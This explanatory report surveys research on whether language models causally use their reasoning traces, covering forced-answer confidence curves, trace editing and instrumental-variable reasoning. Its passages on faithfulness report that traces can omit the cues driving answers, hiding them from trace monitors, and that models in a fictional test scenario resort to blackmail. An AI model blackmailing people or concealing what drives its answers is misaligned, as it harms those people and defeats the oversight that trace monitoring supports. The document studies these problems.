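# Correlational and interventional evidence that a language model uses its reasoning trace

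## Reasoning traces and what it means for a model to use one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out some working before they answer a question. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. It can run from a few sentences to many pages, and it mostly reads like a person's notes while thinking through a problem. Developers read traces to see how a model arrived at an answer, to find errors, and to catch behavior that nobody asked for. What they can learn from a trace depends largely on whether its content affects the answer, or whether the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written.

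Two kinds of evidence bear on whether a model uses its reasoning trace. Correlational evidence comes from signals that researchers measure without changing the trace's content, such as the model's confidence in an answer. Interventional evidence comes from changing the trace and measuring the effect on the answer.

### How a model writes a trace and an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it takes in all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If $q$ is the question and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ are the tokens of the trace, the probability of that particular trace is

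$$P(r_1,\dots,r_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(r_t \mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

Because a model samples its tokens at random, a second run usually produces a different trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats any one trace as a single sample from a distribution of possible traces, and argues that a claim about what caused an answer needs many samples.

Models specially trained in long reasoning write a trace, close it with a marker, and then write their response (*When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, 2026). The response need not depend on the trace, because the model has both the question and the trace in its input and can draw on either when it computes the answer. A model that has memorised a fact may produce it straight from the question, without using the page of reasoning it wrote in between. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham,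 Chen and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the trace is not a cause of the answer merely because it comes first.

Multiple-choice questions make the answer easy to measure. The experimenter takes the model's scores $z_k$ for the option letters at the place where the answer belongs, and converts them into probabilities over the options alone:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This probability is a finer measure than the chosen letter because it can change while the letter stays the same. If the probability of option D falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the model still answers D. Free-form answers need a different measure. For answers that were search queries, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converted the queries into numerical vectors and counted two as the same if their similarity reached 0.9.

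### What counts as use

A model uses its trace, or relies on it, when its answer depends causally on the trace's content. This means that changing the content while keeping the question the same changes the answer, or at least the probabilities over answers. The effect has to come from the change in content, because almost any model will do worse if its trace is replaced with gibberish, and an edit can affect the answer just by looking odd.

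Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, show that at least some text in a trace can steer an answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, choosing questions for which one item (here Einstein) appeared in over 99% of answers. Then they inserted a sentence into the trace giving a reason to leave that item out, and let the model continue from there. The item then appeared in between 7% and 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason.

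How much models use the traces they write unprompted varies a good deal. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Use can also vary between steps of the same trace. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the effect of a single step by slightly shifting the numbers in it, and labels the step "decorative" if this hardly affects the answer.

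Much of the literature discusses this topic under the term "faithfulness", which has more than one meaning. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) mean something close to use, namely how far the probability of the original answer drops after someone tampers with the trace. Others mean whether the trace states what influenced the answer. A trace can have either property without the other.

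### Disclosure, correctness and necessity

A trace discloses a factor if it acknowledges that the factor influenced the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. With one small model on commonsense questions, the traces left out the cue, but the model's confidence in the cued option rose as the trace went on. The trace seems to have led the model to its answer through arguments that didn't mention the cue. With a larger model on graduate-level science questions, the traces acknowledged the cue, but confidence in the cued option was high before the first step and stayed about level, so writing the trace appears to have added little.

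Confidence curves alone can only suggest that text in a trace is idle, meaning that it has little effect on the outcome. Macar and colleagues tested this by intervention. In a fictional scenario where models resort to blackmail, some traces contain sentences about the model's own survival. When the experimenters had the models rewrite their traces until no such sentence remained, the distribution of outcomes barely changed (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no difference). It would therefore be a mistake to read those sentences as the motive for the blackmail.

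Asking the model afterwards cannot replace testing for either property. Hao and colleagues asked the models why Einstein was missing. When the inserted reason was a declared hatred of humans, the models acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of cases and otherwise gave unrelated explanations.

Correctness is also a separate question from whether a model uses its trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a correct final answer from a valid trace, one whose reasoning is sound. Natural-language traces are hard to check mechanically, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems for which a program can verify every step. On the hardest problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and over half of those traces passed every check of syntax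 and arithmetic. It is unclear how far this result applies to large models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer, and found that the argument for that answer had actually failed in only two.

None of these figures measures whether a model uses its trace. A model that follows a wrong trace to a wrong answer is clearly using it, and a model that writes a flawless derivation might have given the same answer without it.

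A trace is necessary if the model could not have reached the answer with no trace at all. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead calls a trace necessary if perturbing it changes the answer, which is what this report calls use. Researchers can test for necessity by forbidding the trace. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, and reported the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that length at probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model came close to exhausting the test suite.

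So strong models can do a fair amount of work without writing anything down, but they may still use a trace once they have written one. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 42% on a set of logic questions without a trace and 43% with one. Yet cutting the trace short changed its answers more often on these questions than on any of the other seven tasks except the algebra problems, so the trace affected its answers even though it raised accuracy by only one point.

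### Why readers of traces care

Jia and Mu (2026) argue in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that a monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads traces for signs of trouble, learns something only if the trace causally shapes the output. This is slightly too strong. Reasoning written after the conclusion was already fixed may still accurately describe how the model reached it, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. But if that description were false, the answer would be the same, and the reader would have no sign of the error. When the model uses its trace, there is at least one causal link between the text and the output. That is still not enough for a monitor, because a trace can influence the answer and omit the factor that matters.

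### One question through both kinds of evidence

An algebra question from Lanham and colleagues shows how researchers gather this evidence. In the question, 30% of an invented people own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must work out what percentage of the whole people has at least four. The options include 24% (B), 4.67% (C) and 7.2% (D). In its four-sentence trace, the model repeats the 30%, repeats the 24%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and names option D.

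To follow the model's confidence, an experimenter cuts the trace after each sentence and demands an answer on the spot. This is a forced answer. In a model with separate phases the experimenter adds the marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer; Lewis-Lim and colleagues append an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. If $a$ is the answer the model gave after its full trace and $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the steps, the confidence after step $i$ is

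$$c_i=P(a \mid q,s_1,\dots,s_i),$$

and the sequence $c_0,\dots,c_N$ is the confidence trajectory. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of D is 0.30 before the trace begins, 0.30 after the first sentence, 0.35 after the second, 0.95 after the multiplication and 0.99 at the end. The first two sentences only copy the question, so one would expect little from them. The jump comes where the trace does the sum. Another model might start at 0.95 and stay there. Both shapes occur in practice: Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that forced answers from two large models were highly accurate from the outset on questions that mostly need recall, but began near chance on harder science questions and improved gradually.

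The jump at the multiplication suggests that the model uses the trace, but it isn't conclusive because nobody has changed what the trace contains. The same model wrote every sentence of the trace in response to the same question, so whatever led it to write "7.2%" may also have raised the probability of D independently of the trace (a confounder).

Intervening on the trace can show which of the two explanations is right. Lanham and colleagues replaced the second sentence of the trace with one giving the share as 20%, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%, and chose C, 4.67%. The question still gave the share as 24%, so the false number in the trace must have caused the change, unless the model went wrong by chance when sampling new tokens. Repeated runs with and without the edit can rule out chance.

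The example also shows that a changed answer is a rough measure. Six per cent was not among the options, and 7.2% is slightly closer to it than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the nearest option, it would have answered D, and the test would have recorded no effect even though the error had carried through the working.

### Holding later steps in place or letting the model continue

The experimenters used an edit-and-regenerate test on the television question, in which they changed part of the trace, let the model write the rest, and compared the answers. Jia and Mu sort the outcomes of such tests into three types. The model may ignore the edit and reach 7.2%, write that the question gave 24% and correct the error, or follow the false number, as it did here.

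A fixed-trace test changes the same sentence in the completed trace, keeps everything else, and asks only for the answer. The model would then see 20% in one sentence, followed by the original multiplication of 0.24 by 0.3, the result 7.2% and the statement that D is correct, so it would very likely answer D. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the great majority of edits to single steps had no meaningful effect when the rest of the trace was intact. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since other steps still contain the information needed for the answer.

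So the two tests can disagree about the same sentence without either being wrong. Editing the sentence while holding the later steps fixed measures what it contributes to the answer beyond what those steps contribute. If the model regenerates the later steps, the edit can change them too, which *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives as its reason for regenerating. But the model may also write the deleted content again later, as Macar and colleagues observed. In that case, a small effect may mean only that the model undid the edit.

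The difference could also go the other way, because a model that would catch a false product if it could keep writing may accept it when it has to answer at once. Jia and Mu prefer continuation for a different reason: a separate request for the final answer lets the model solve the problem again from the question. Continuation does not really prevent this, because the question stays in the input throughout, but any new working is more likely to appear in the text.

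Writing a trace is different from reading one. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had a small model work through school arithmetic problems and forced it to answer before the first step and after each one. Its answers were right 1.5% of the time before the first step and 56% of the time after the last, so the model developed its answer while writing the trace. A fixed-trace test starts after the trace is written, so it measures how a model reads a finished text, even one it wrote itself.

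The same name can refer to different tests. Lanham and colleagues use "adding mistakes" to mean corrupting a sentence of the trace and having the model write the rest. Resck and colleagues use it to mean replacing one word of the trace with its antonym and measuring the probability of the original answer.

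## What each kind of evidence has to assume

Correlational and interventional evidence both rest on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data. Statisticians and economists worked out most of these assumptions for medical trials and market data. The assumptions apply to language models with some changes, and a few are easier to satisfy in experiments on a model than in trials on patients.

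### Observing a trace and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. For a language model answering a question, the graph has three possible arrows. One runs from the question to the reasoning trace, because the model reads the question before it writes the trace. Another runs from the trace to the answer. The third runs directly from the question to the answer, because the question is still in the input when the model answers. A model uses its trace if the trace affects the answer. Since the question influences both the trace and the answer, the two can correlate even if the trace has no effect on the answer.

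The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable has the value $x$ from setting it to $x$, which he writes as $do(x)$. Fish prices show why the distinction matters. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) uses one dealer's sales of whiting at a New York fish market over 111 days. When the price was 10% higher, the dealer sold about 5.4% less. But the price may have been high because many buyers wanted fish that day, so this comparison mixes the effect of price with the effect of demand. The weather changes the catch, and so the price, independently of demand. An estimate based on price differences between stormy and fair days puts the drop in sales for a 10% higher price at about 10.8%, though with a wide margin of error.

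Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give the general rule. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. With question $q$, trace $r$ and answer $a$, this is

$$P(q,r,a)=P(q)\,P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r).$$

Setting the trace replaces the middle factor and leaves the other two alone. Across many questions, the probabilities of an answer after setting a trace and after observing it are

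$$P(a\mid do(r))=\sum_q P(q)\,P(a\mid q,r),\qquad P(a\mid r)=\sum_q P(q\mid r)\,P(a\mid q,r).$$

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the questions, because observing a trace gives evidence about which question produced it and setting a trace does not.

If the experimenter studies a single question, the sums disappear and both formulas reduce to $P(a\mid q,r)$. So for one fixed question, observing a trace and setting it give the same probabilities. This depends on how the software samples. Let $u_1$ be the random numbers that pick the tokens of the trace and $u_2$ the ones that pick the answer. The trace is then a function $f(q,u_1)$ and the answer a function $g(q,r,u_2)$. Because the software draws $u_1$ and $u_2$ independently,

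$$P\big(g(q,r,u_2)=a \mid f(q,u_1)=r\big)=P\big(g(q,r,u_2)=a\big).$$

The left side is the probability after observing $r$, and the right side is the probability after setting it.

The argument assumes that the trace is fully visible, so that $r$ contains everything the model wrote before the answer. It also assumes that the model could have written the trace, because nobody can observe a trace with zero probability. The argument still holds when internal activations carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, because a standard language model computes those activations from the text. The same question and trace therefore give the same activations, apart from rounding.

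The random draws therefore act as a small experiment. An intervention need not involve a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way. If two runs on the same question diverge by chance at one token and then tend to reach different answers, the divergence is a cause of the difference.

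In the invented confidence curve for the television question, the probability of D jumped from 0.35 to 0.95 at the multiplication. The inputs behind those two forced answers differ only in the multiplication sentence, so adding that sentence caused the jump. This doesn't show that the number in the sentence mattered. A network computes at every token it processes, so it might have worked out 7.2% from the question while processing the sentence.

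### Where confounding comes back

Most correlational studies compare many questions, so observing a trace is no longer equivalent to setting it. Difficulty is the obvious confounder. A model may write short, confident traces for easy questions and also get those questions right, but that doesn't mean shortening its traces would make it more accurate. Pooling groups of questions can even reverse a relation that holds within every group (Simpson's paradox). Comparisons between models have a similar weakness, because training that changes how a model writes its traces can also change how well it answers without them.

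Selecting traces can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions from memory and writes a sound trace for 50, and the two are unrelated, so that each combination occurs 25 times. It answers correctly if it has either the memory or a sound trace, which makes 75 correct answers. If an experimenter keeps only those 75, the model could have answered from memory in all 25 cases with a flawed trace, but in only half of the 50 with a sound one. Editing the flawed traces would then have little effect, because the selection removed every case in which a flawed trace led to a wrong answer. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model detects and ignores flawed traces.

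Hidden reasoning breaks the condition that the trace be fully visible. If a developer publishes only a summary, the hidden text can determine both the summary and the answer. Many reasoning models also write a long stretch of "thinking" and then a shorter set of steps before the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate variables for this reason. A study of only the shorter steps would miss the thinking, which is a common cause of the steps and the answer.

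Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's answer from its activations partway through a trace. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain information about the answer. But the question and the text so far, which produce those activations, also influence the answer through many other activations that the probe ignores, so the answer might stay the same if someone erased the signal that the probe reads.

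### An edit as an instrument

Editing removes this confounding for the text the experimenter replaces. Eberhardt's *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables* explains that an intervention with full control over a variable makes it independent of its usual causes, including hidden ones. In an edit-and-regenerate test, however, the experimenter has full control only over the edited sentence. The model writes the rest and may either adopt the changed content or correct it, so the edit can influence the later reasoning but does not fully control it.

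Economists have a theory of pushes of this kind that Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) developed into its modern form in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*. An instrument is a variable that changes a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The paper uses the example of a trial in which researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. The letter is the instrument, vaccination is the treatment, and a flu-related hospital visit is the outcome. Among 2,861 patients, the letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered the rate of hospital visits by 1.5 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a reduction in hospital visits of about 12.5 points for patients who got the vaccine because of the letter, again with a large margin of error.

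In a trace, the instrument $Z$ is the edit, the treatment $D$ is the step's content as the later working takes it up, and the outcome $Y$ is the answer. Let $D=1$ if the later working adopts the changed content and $D=0$ if it keeps the original. If $Y(z,d)$ is the answer that the model would give under edit status $z$ and content $d$, the exclusion condition is

$$Y(1,d)=Y(0,d)\quad\text{for } d=0,1.$$

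Editing the trace must affect the answer only through the trace's content. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) compares this to a missing arrow from the instrument to the outcome. The flu study would violate the assumption if doctors who received the letter also told their patients to avoid exposure to the virus. An edited trace violates it if the new sentence's odd wording makes the model less accurate.

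The other requirements are easier to meet. The instrument must be as good as randomly assigned, which an experimenter can ensure by picking the traces to edit at random or by running every trace both with and without the edit. It must change the treatment in at least some cases. It must also never push the treatment in the wrong direction, which economists call monotonicity. A trace would violate monotonicity if the model would have produced the changed content without the edit, but avoided it with the edit because the edit made it more careful. This is possible but probably rare.

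The resulting figure applies only to cases in which the instrument changed the treatment. Imbens and Angrist (1994) call it a local average treatment effect. In the flu study, nobody can identify the patients it applies to, because no patient was observed both with and without the letter to their doctor. But an experimenter with a language model can restart the same trace from the same point many times, with and without the edit, and see where the later working changed.

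### Edits that change several things at once

Eberhardt and Scheines define an intervention on a variable as a direct cause of that variable and of nothing else, and they say the philosopher James Woodward requires something similar. They call an intervention "fat-hand" if it moves two variables together. Replacing a sentence in a trace is nearly always fat-handed to some degree. For example, a replacement with a false number may also differ from the original in length and wording, and it may contradict the sentences around it.

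Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran into this problem when they tried different edits. When they mixed up the names in a trace or shuffled its steps, the models typically abandoned the trace and began a new line of reasoning. They therefore chose edits that kept the models on the given path, replacing numbers with random digits in mathematical problems and negating the last third of the statements in logic problems. They chose the last third because negating statements at the beginning or in the middle had made no significant difference. This was sensible for their purpose, but they picked the edits partly because those edits had an effect, so their estimates probably overstate how much a typical step matters.

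A treatment can also come in several versions, a problem the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán have analysed. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes one component that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it. The same total can come from different mixtures, so a change in total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart. "Corrupting a step" is ambiguous in the same way. Changing 24% to 20% and changing it to 2,400% both corrupt the television trace, but a model might well follow the first error and reject the second. A study that reports the effect of errors in general has averaged over the errors it used.

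Softer interventions reduce these side effects. Eberhardt and Scheines contrast assigning people an income at random with adding $10,000 a year to what they already earn. The added money leaves the usual causes of income in place. Resampling a sentence is a stochastic intervention that resembles adding the money, because the replacement comes from the model's own distribution.

### A worked example

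Suppose an experimenter edits one step in each of 100 traces and lets the model continue. The later working adopts the changed content in 50 traces, and the answer changes in 30. If the edit affects answers only through the working, all 30 changed answers are among those 50 traces, and the effect where the content changed is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.50}=60\%.$$

The raw figure of 30% understates how much the answer depends on the content, because in half the traces the content never changed.

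Now suppose the experimenter also runs a null control, such as rewording the same step without changing its meaning, and 10 of the 100 answers change anyway. The exclusion condition has evidently failed for the raw figure, since editing and continuing can change answers without any change in content. Subtracting the ten gives

$$\frac{0.30-0.10}{0.50}=40\%.$$

Both calculations are special cases of one formula, in which $Y=1$ now means that the answer changed and $Z=0$ is the comparison condition:

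$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)-P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}{P(D=1\mid Z=1)-P(D=1\mid Z=0)}.$$

The division relies on exclusion and monotonicity. The 60% figure also requires that neither the answers nor the content would have changed without the edit. The 40% figure drops the requirement about answers but still requires that the null control, the reworded step, changes no content. If the reworded step had changed the content of 10 traces, the denominator would be 0.40 and the result 50%.

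The subtraction needs the null control to have the same side effects as the real edit. A mild rewording probably disturbs a model less than a false number does, in which case the subtraction removes too little and 40% is still too high. It also assumes that side effects and content effects add up without overlapping. Suppose instead that side effects change one answer in ten at random, including some that the content would have changed anyway. The share $c$ of answers that the content changes then satisfies

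$$1-(1-c)(1-0.10)=0.30,$$

which gives $c\approx0.22$ and an effect of about 44% where the content changed.

*Instrumental Variables* gives a partial check on exclusion. If exclusion holds and the outcome is yes-or-no, the instrument's effect on the outcome cannot be larger than its effect on the treatment. If the edit had changed 60 answers but the working in only 50 traces, something other than the working must have affected the answers. The 30 answers that did change pass this test, but so would many results where the edit had serious side effects. Looking for changed answers in traces where the working stayed the same is more informative. Even the null control is an imperfect placebo, because the model reads both kinds of edit and can respond to the difference.

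### Text the model would never write

To learn from observation what follows a given trace, researchers need the model to produce that trace sometimes, a requirement statisticians call positivity. Editing the trace avoids this requirement, because the model returns an answer for any text, even one in which every number is wrong. That answer is a real effect of the text. But if the model would write such a text only once in a billion runs, the answer may be weak evidence of how the model uses the traces it normally writes.

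Positivity always holds formally, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero, but it often fails in practice. Many sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, and at a temperature setting of zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. Bao and colleagues ran all their experiments at temperature zero, so each prompt has exactly one possible trace, and any edit produces a text that the model would never have written under those settings. Their results are still valid measurements of how the models respond to altered text, but applying the same figures to ordinary runs requires a further assumption.

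If an edit to the reasoning trace is small enough to look natural, the model can often repair it from the surrounding text, but an edit large enough to prevent repair is more likely to look unlike anything the model would write.

### Backup causes

An edit can have no effect even when the model took its answer from the trace. Suppose a model copies "Paris" from a line in its trace, but would have recalled "Paris" from memory if the line had been missing. Deleting the line doesn't change the answer, so a test for dependence finds none. A later step in the trace can also supply the answer when an earlier line is edited, as the line with "7.2%" did in the fixed-trace test on the television question. A different edit might still reveal the link, since the model might answer "Lyon" if the line said "Lyon" instead of "Paris".

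A model that writes out the steps of a sum may also be able to calculate the answer directly. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got 95.8% of nine-digit sums right when it answered directly, but only 37.2% when it wrote out the steps. Corrupting the steps left its accuracy on addition almost unchanged, which could mean that it used the trace but fell back on direct calculation, or that it didn't use the trace at all. Other results favour the second explanation. Giving the model perfect steps didn't raise its accuracy, and in 64.8% of the six-digit sums it wrote wrong steps followed by the right total.

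### Sorting models and tasks by their causal structure

Bao and colleagues used edits to determine which arrows are present for four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on six tasks in arithmetic and logic. To test the arrow from trace to answer, they gave the model corrupted steps and, for four of the datasets, perfect ones. To test the other arrow into the answer, they held the steps constant and either reworded the instructions or added a remark recommending a wrong answer. The question stayed the same, so this second test covers only the instructions around it. They counted an arrow as present if accuracy changed significantly ($p<0.01$).

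The two tests distinguish four possible structures. In a causal chain, the instructions affect the answer only through the trace. In a common cause, the instructions affect both the trace and the answer, but the trace does not affect the answer. Bao and colleagues interpret the trace in this case as an explanation of an answer the model was already likely to give. In full connection, the trace and the instructions both affect the answer directly. In isolation, neither affects it. Fu and colleagues, an overlapping team, later extended the method to reasoning models.

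| Structure | Trace affects answer | Instructions affect answer directly | Bao and colleagues, 24 combinations | Fu and colleagues, ordinary models, 30 combinations | Fu and colleagues, reasoning models, 30 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | no | yes | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | yes | yes | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | no | no | 5 | 8 | 1 |

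Some cases clearly fit their labels. GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, show a causal chain. Corrupted steps cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and perfect steps raised it to 100%, while changes to the instructions had almost no effect. Its results on addition show the pattern of a common cause, because neither kind of step made a significant difference but a misleading remark in the instructions cut accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8%.

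Other labels depend on the size of the dataset. A misleading remark lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, a logic test with 204 questions, but this did not count as an effect. A drop of 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which has 600 questions, did count. Accuracy can also miss changes in the answers, because it stays the same when the model switches from one wrong answer to another, and corrections can cancel out new errors.

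The labels also depend on the choice of edits. When Fu and colleagues reclassified the original four models using only harmful edits, seven of the 24 labels changed. GPT-4 on GSM8K moved from causal chain to isolation, which they interpret as answering from memory. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4 clearly needed the trace for many of these problems. In the earlier experiments, it solved 49.6% of them when it had to answer directly and 94.6% when it wrote a trace. It still solved 93.2% after the experimenters put random content into parts of the trace, but it more likely recovered the answers from the undamaged text, or worked them out again, than remembered them.

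Reasoning models appear to do much better, with causal chains in 63% of cases against 30% for ordinary models. Three models that learned from a stronger model's traces (distillation) reached 50% each, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reached 83%. Full connections also count as use of the trace, because the trace affects the answer in those cases too. Causal chains and full connections together account for 28 of 30 cases among reasoning models and 16 of 30 among ordinary ones.

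Fu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the improvement, but the models also differ in size and starting point, which confounds the comparison. A cleaner test gave one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, further reinforcement learning. The number of tasks with a causal chain rose from one to four out of six, but the average relative loss of accuracy from corrupted steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The new chains appeared because misleading remarks in the instructions no longer had a significant effect on those tasks. The training seems to have made the model harder to mislead without making it depend more on its trace.

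For DeepSeek-R1, Fu and colleagues also replaced parts of the long thinking text with random content while keeping the later steps unchanged. This had no significant effect on any of the six tasks. On three-digit multiplication, accuracy went from 99.0% to 98.8%, whereas randomising the later steps reduced it to 65.2%. The thinking text probably shaped the later steps, but this test can't measure that effect because it holds those steps fixed.

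## Tracking confidence in the answer through the trace

Editing a trace requires deciding what to change. It is simpler to leave the trace as the model wrote it and force an answer after every step, which produces the confidence trajectory introduced with the television question. Lewis-Lim and colleagues plotted these trajectories for eight models to find out whether a trace guides a model to its answer or justifies an answer it already had.

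### Eight models and five sets of questions

For each question, the experimenters tracked $c_i$, the model's probability after step $i$ for option $a$, the option it chose after its full trace. They computed this probability counting only the option letters. The prompt told the models to leave two line breaks between steps, and the experimenters split the traces there.

Three of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them on example responses and human feedback. These were Llama-8B-Instruct and the versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B had also been trained with reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning. The remaining three, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

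The questions came from CSQA (commonsense), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts), MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries), the LSAT (law-school admission), and GPQA (graduate-level science). GPQA served as a harder comparison. Earlier research had found that a trace adds little accuracy on most of the others.

The distilled models' final answers differed from their answers before the trace in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for the two reasoning models. These averages combine datasets with very different results. On the LSAT's analytical puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 32% without a trace and 89% with one, so its answer must have changed on at least 57% of them. On CSQA, it scored one point lower with the trace. The average for reasoning models would have been much higher if the datasets had included more puzzles.

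The instruction-tuned models' confidence in the answer stayed flat through the trace on most tasks but changed more on GPQA. Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern. QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. The distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply near the end and frequently on the last step.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues stretched all curves to a common length and averaged them, which can turn sudden jumps at different places into a gentle slope. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, examined individual traces and found that confidence usually rises in one jump. In 3,119 traces by the model gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest gain in confidence from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 43% to 68% of the trace for this model, depending on the dataset, and after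 only 13% to 23% for Gemma 4. But they excluded every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning or gained less than 0.5 in confidence, so their sample could not contain a flat curve.

### Flat curves

Datta and colleagues found that the forced answers of Qwen3-4B changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Stopping traces early saved about 500 tokens per query for a 2% drop in accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the text is unnecessary for accuracy. But a flat curve doesn't show that the model ignored the rest of the trace, because a model can use text that doesn't change its confidence.

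Suppose the model has worked out 7.2% for the television question and then repeats the multiplication as a check. It gets the same result, so the probability of D stays at 0.95. If the second result had been different, the model might have found an error and switched answers. Its answer therefore depends on the result of the check, but the curve can't show this because it only records the effect of the result the model actually got. Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is one reason they don't treat an unchanged answer as proof of rationalisation.

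A curve can also look flat because confidence is already close to 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.998 adds less than 0.02 to the probability, but it multiplies the odds on the answer by about ten, as much as a rise from 0.30 to 0.81 does. The first rise is barely visible on a probability scale. Plotting the log-odds, $\ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$, would show it, but would also make small measurement errors near 0 and 1 look large.

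Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested the effect of replacing steps at which the probability of the correct answer hardly changes. They measured this probability at the end of each step with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its internal activations. In each of 1,733 traces, they replaced the text of one such step with text of the same length from another question's trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement one or two steps away, or at a random step, lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

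On average, a flat stretch seems to matter less than the text around it. The difference is small because the rest of the trace stayed in place and no single step mattered much. On PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark in which each step builds closely on earlier ones, replacing the flat step lowered the score by 8.8 points.

### Rises and jumps

A rising curve is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because part of the rise comes from choosing the model's final answer as $a$, which makes $c_N$ nearly always high. Even if the model's forced answers drifted at random from step to step, the curve for the final answer would still climb towards the end. A rise also doesn't show that the reasoning is good. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that average confidence rises even in traces that end in a wrong answer.

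Small movements may be noise. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues counted about three flips per trace in which the forced answer changed and then returned to its earlier value within a few steps. They filtered these out by accepting a new answer only once it had held for several steps in a row.

The late jumps in distilled models have two possible explanations, and both would produce the same confidence curve. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the models needed the whole trace to arrive at the answer. Alternatively, a model may have worked out the answer much earlier but been unable to express it when interrupted. Traces often close with a sentence such as "so the answer must be B", after which the model only has to copy the letter, so its confidence in B would stay low until the letter appeared and then jump.

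Jumps in the middle of a trace are harder to dismiss in this way, although a model may well state its answer there and spend the rest of the trace checking it. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. They tested this by shifting numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, and in 61% when they changed a fifth of the numbers up to and including the jump and deleted everything after it.

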